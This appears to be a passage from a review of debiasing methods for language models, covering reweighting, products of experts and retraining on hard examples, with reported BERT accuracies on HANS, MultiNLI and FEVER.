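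Other recent interpretability methods edit image representations after training. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a linear probe predicted race from face images with 71.4% accuracy, and still reached 70.9% after an existing method replaced the 100 numbers in the representation most associated with race. Removing ten directions from the representation lowered accuracy to 19.1%, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) instead changes only certain attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. Both methods show how researchers can look for a shortcut inside a trained network, though neither uses reweighting.

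### Errors at low word overlap

BERT also tends to reject true entailments when the sentences share few words, an error that can't be measured with HANS. Rajaee and colleagues tested whether debiasing corrects it, using longer fine-tuning, a product of experts with TinyBERT, and a second round of training on 66,000 examples that a simple model had failed to learn or had forgotten.

On the non-entailed half of HANS, the second round of training raised BERT's accuracy from 29.3% to 55.9%, and the product of experts raised it to 62.2%. At low overlap, all three methods did about as well as ordinary training. The experiments didn't include instance weights, although the second round has a similar effect because it gives hard examples extra influence. Weights from a bias-only model that takes the amount of overlap as input could in principle correct errors at both high and low overlap.

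Balancing very small training sets didn't prevent the bias either. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned it on 16 examples per label, spread evenly over four levels of overlap, it scored 95.6% and 9.3%. Most of the larger balanced sets gave less extreme results, but the scores often varied widely between runs.

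### Whether down-weighted examples also teach the task

Reweighting assumes that the main model will use the shortcut on the examples the bias-only model gets right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption by deleting one word at a time and recording how much each model's score for the correct label changed. If different words mattered to the two models, they classed the models as handling the example differently. Human judgements on 1,000 examples agreed closely with this measure.

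On MultiNLI, BERT and the bias-only model relied on different words in about 32% of the examples that both got right. The share was also about a third on FEVER with a claim-only model, and close to half with TinyBERT. In one example, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting wastes training data, and suggest down-weighting less for labels where the two models differ most often.

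This evidence is indirect. The paper acknowledges that BERT may have relied on a different shortcut, and BERT was not retrained with the examples restored. The weights also balance the labels, which can require down-weighting an example even if BERT would solve it properly.

Training experiments give more direct support. Ravichander and colleagues compared reweighting with filtering out the biased examples on the synonym task. Filtering's performance fell fastest as the shortcut became more common, because it left less training data. When they added wrong labels, the filtered models also relied on the hidden second shortcut more than models trained with any other method. The examples that reweighting keeps at low weight therefore seem useful. The improvements from annealing and from adding a constant to the minimax weights also support this conclusion.

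Giving examples low weights can still reduce accuracy. When Ravichander and colleagues planted only the shortcut that reweighting targeted, reweighting helped BERT compare two numbers but hurt its performance on three other tasks. Accuracy on examples without the shortcut fell from 99.9% to 90.0% on the "and" and "or" task, from 72.1% to 68.4% on synonyms, and from 85.3% to 83.2% on sums. Ordinary training had taught BERT much of these tasks despite the shortcut, so down-weighting probably made it learn less from useful examples.

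Conflicting examples may also matter less than the theory of reweighting suggests. Rajaee and colleagues removed the 782 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap from their second round of training. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell from 55.9% to 50.3%, still far above the original 29.3%. When they removed all 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, accuracy was 51.1%. They infer that such examples aren't the main reason the method works. However, the model had already seen these pairs in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could do without them.
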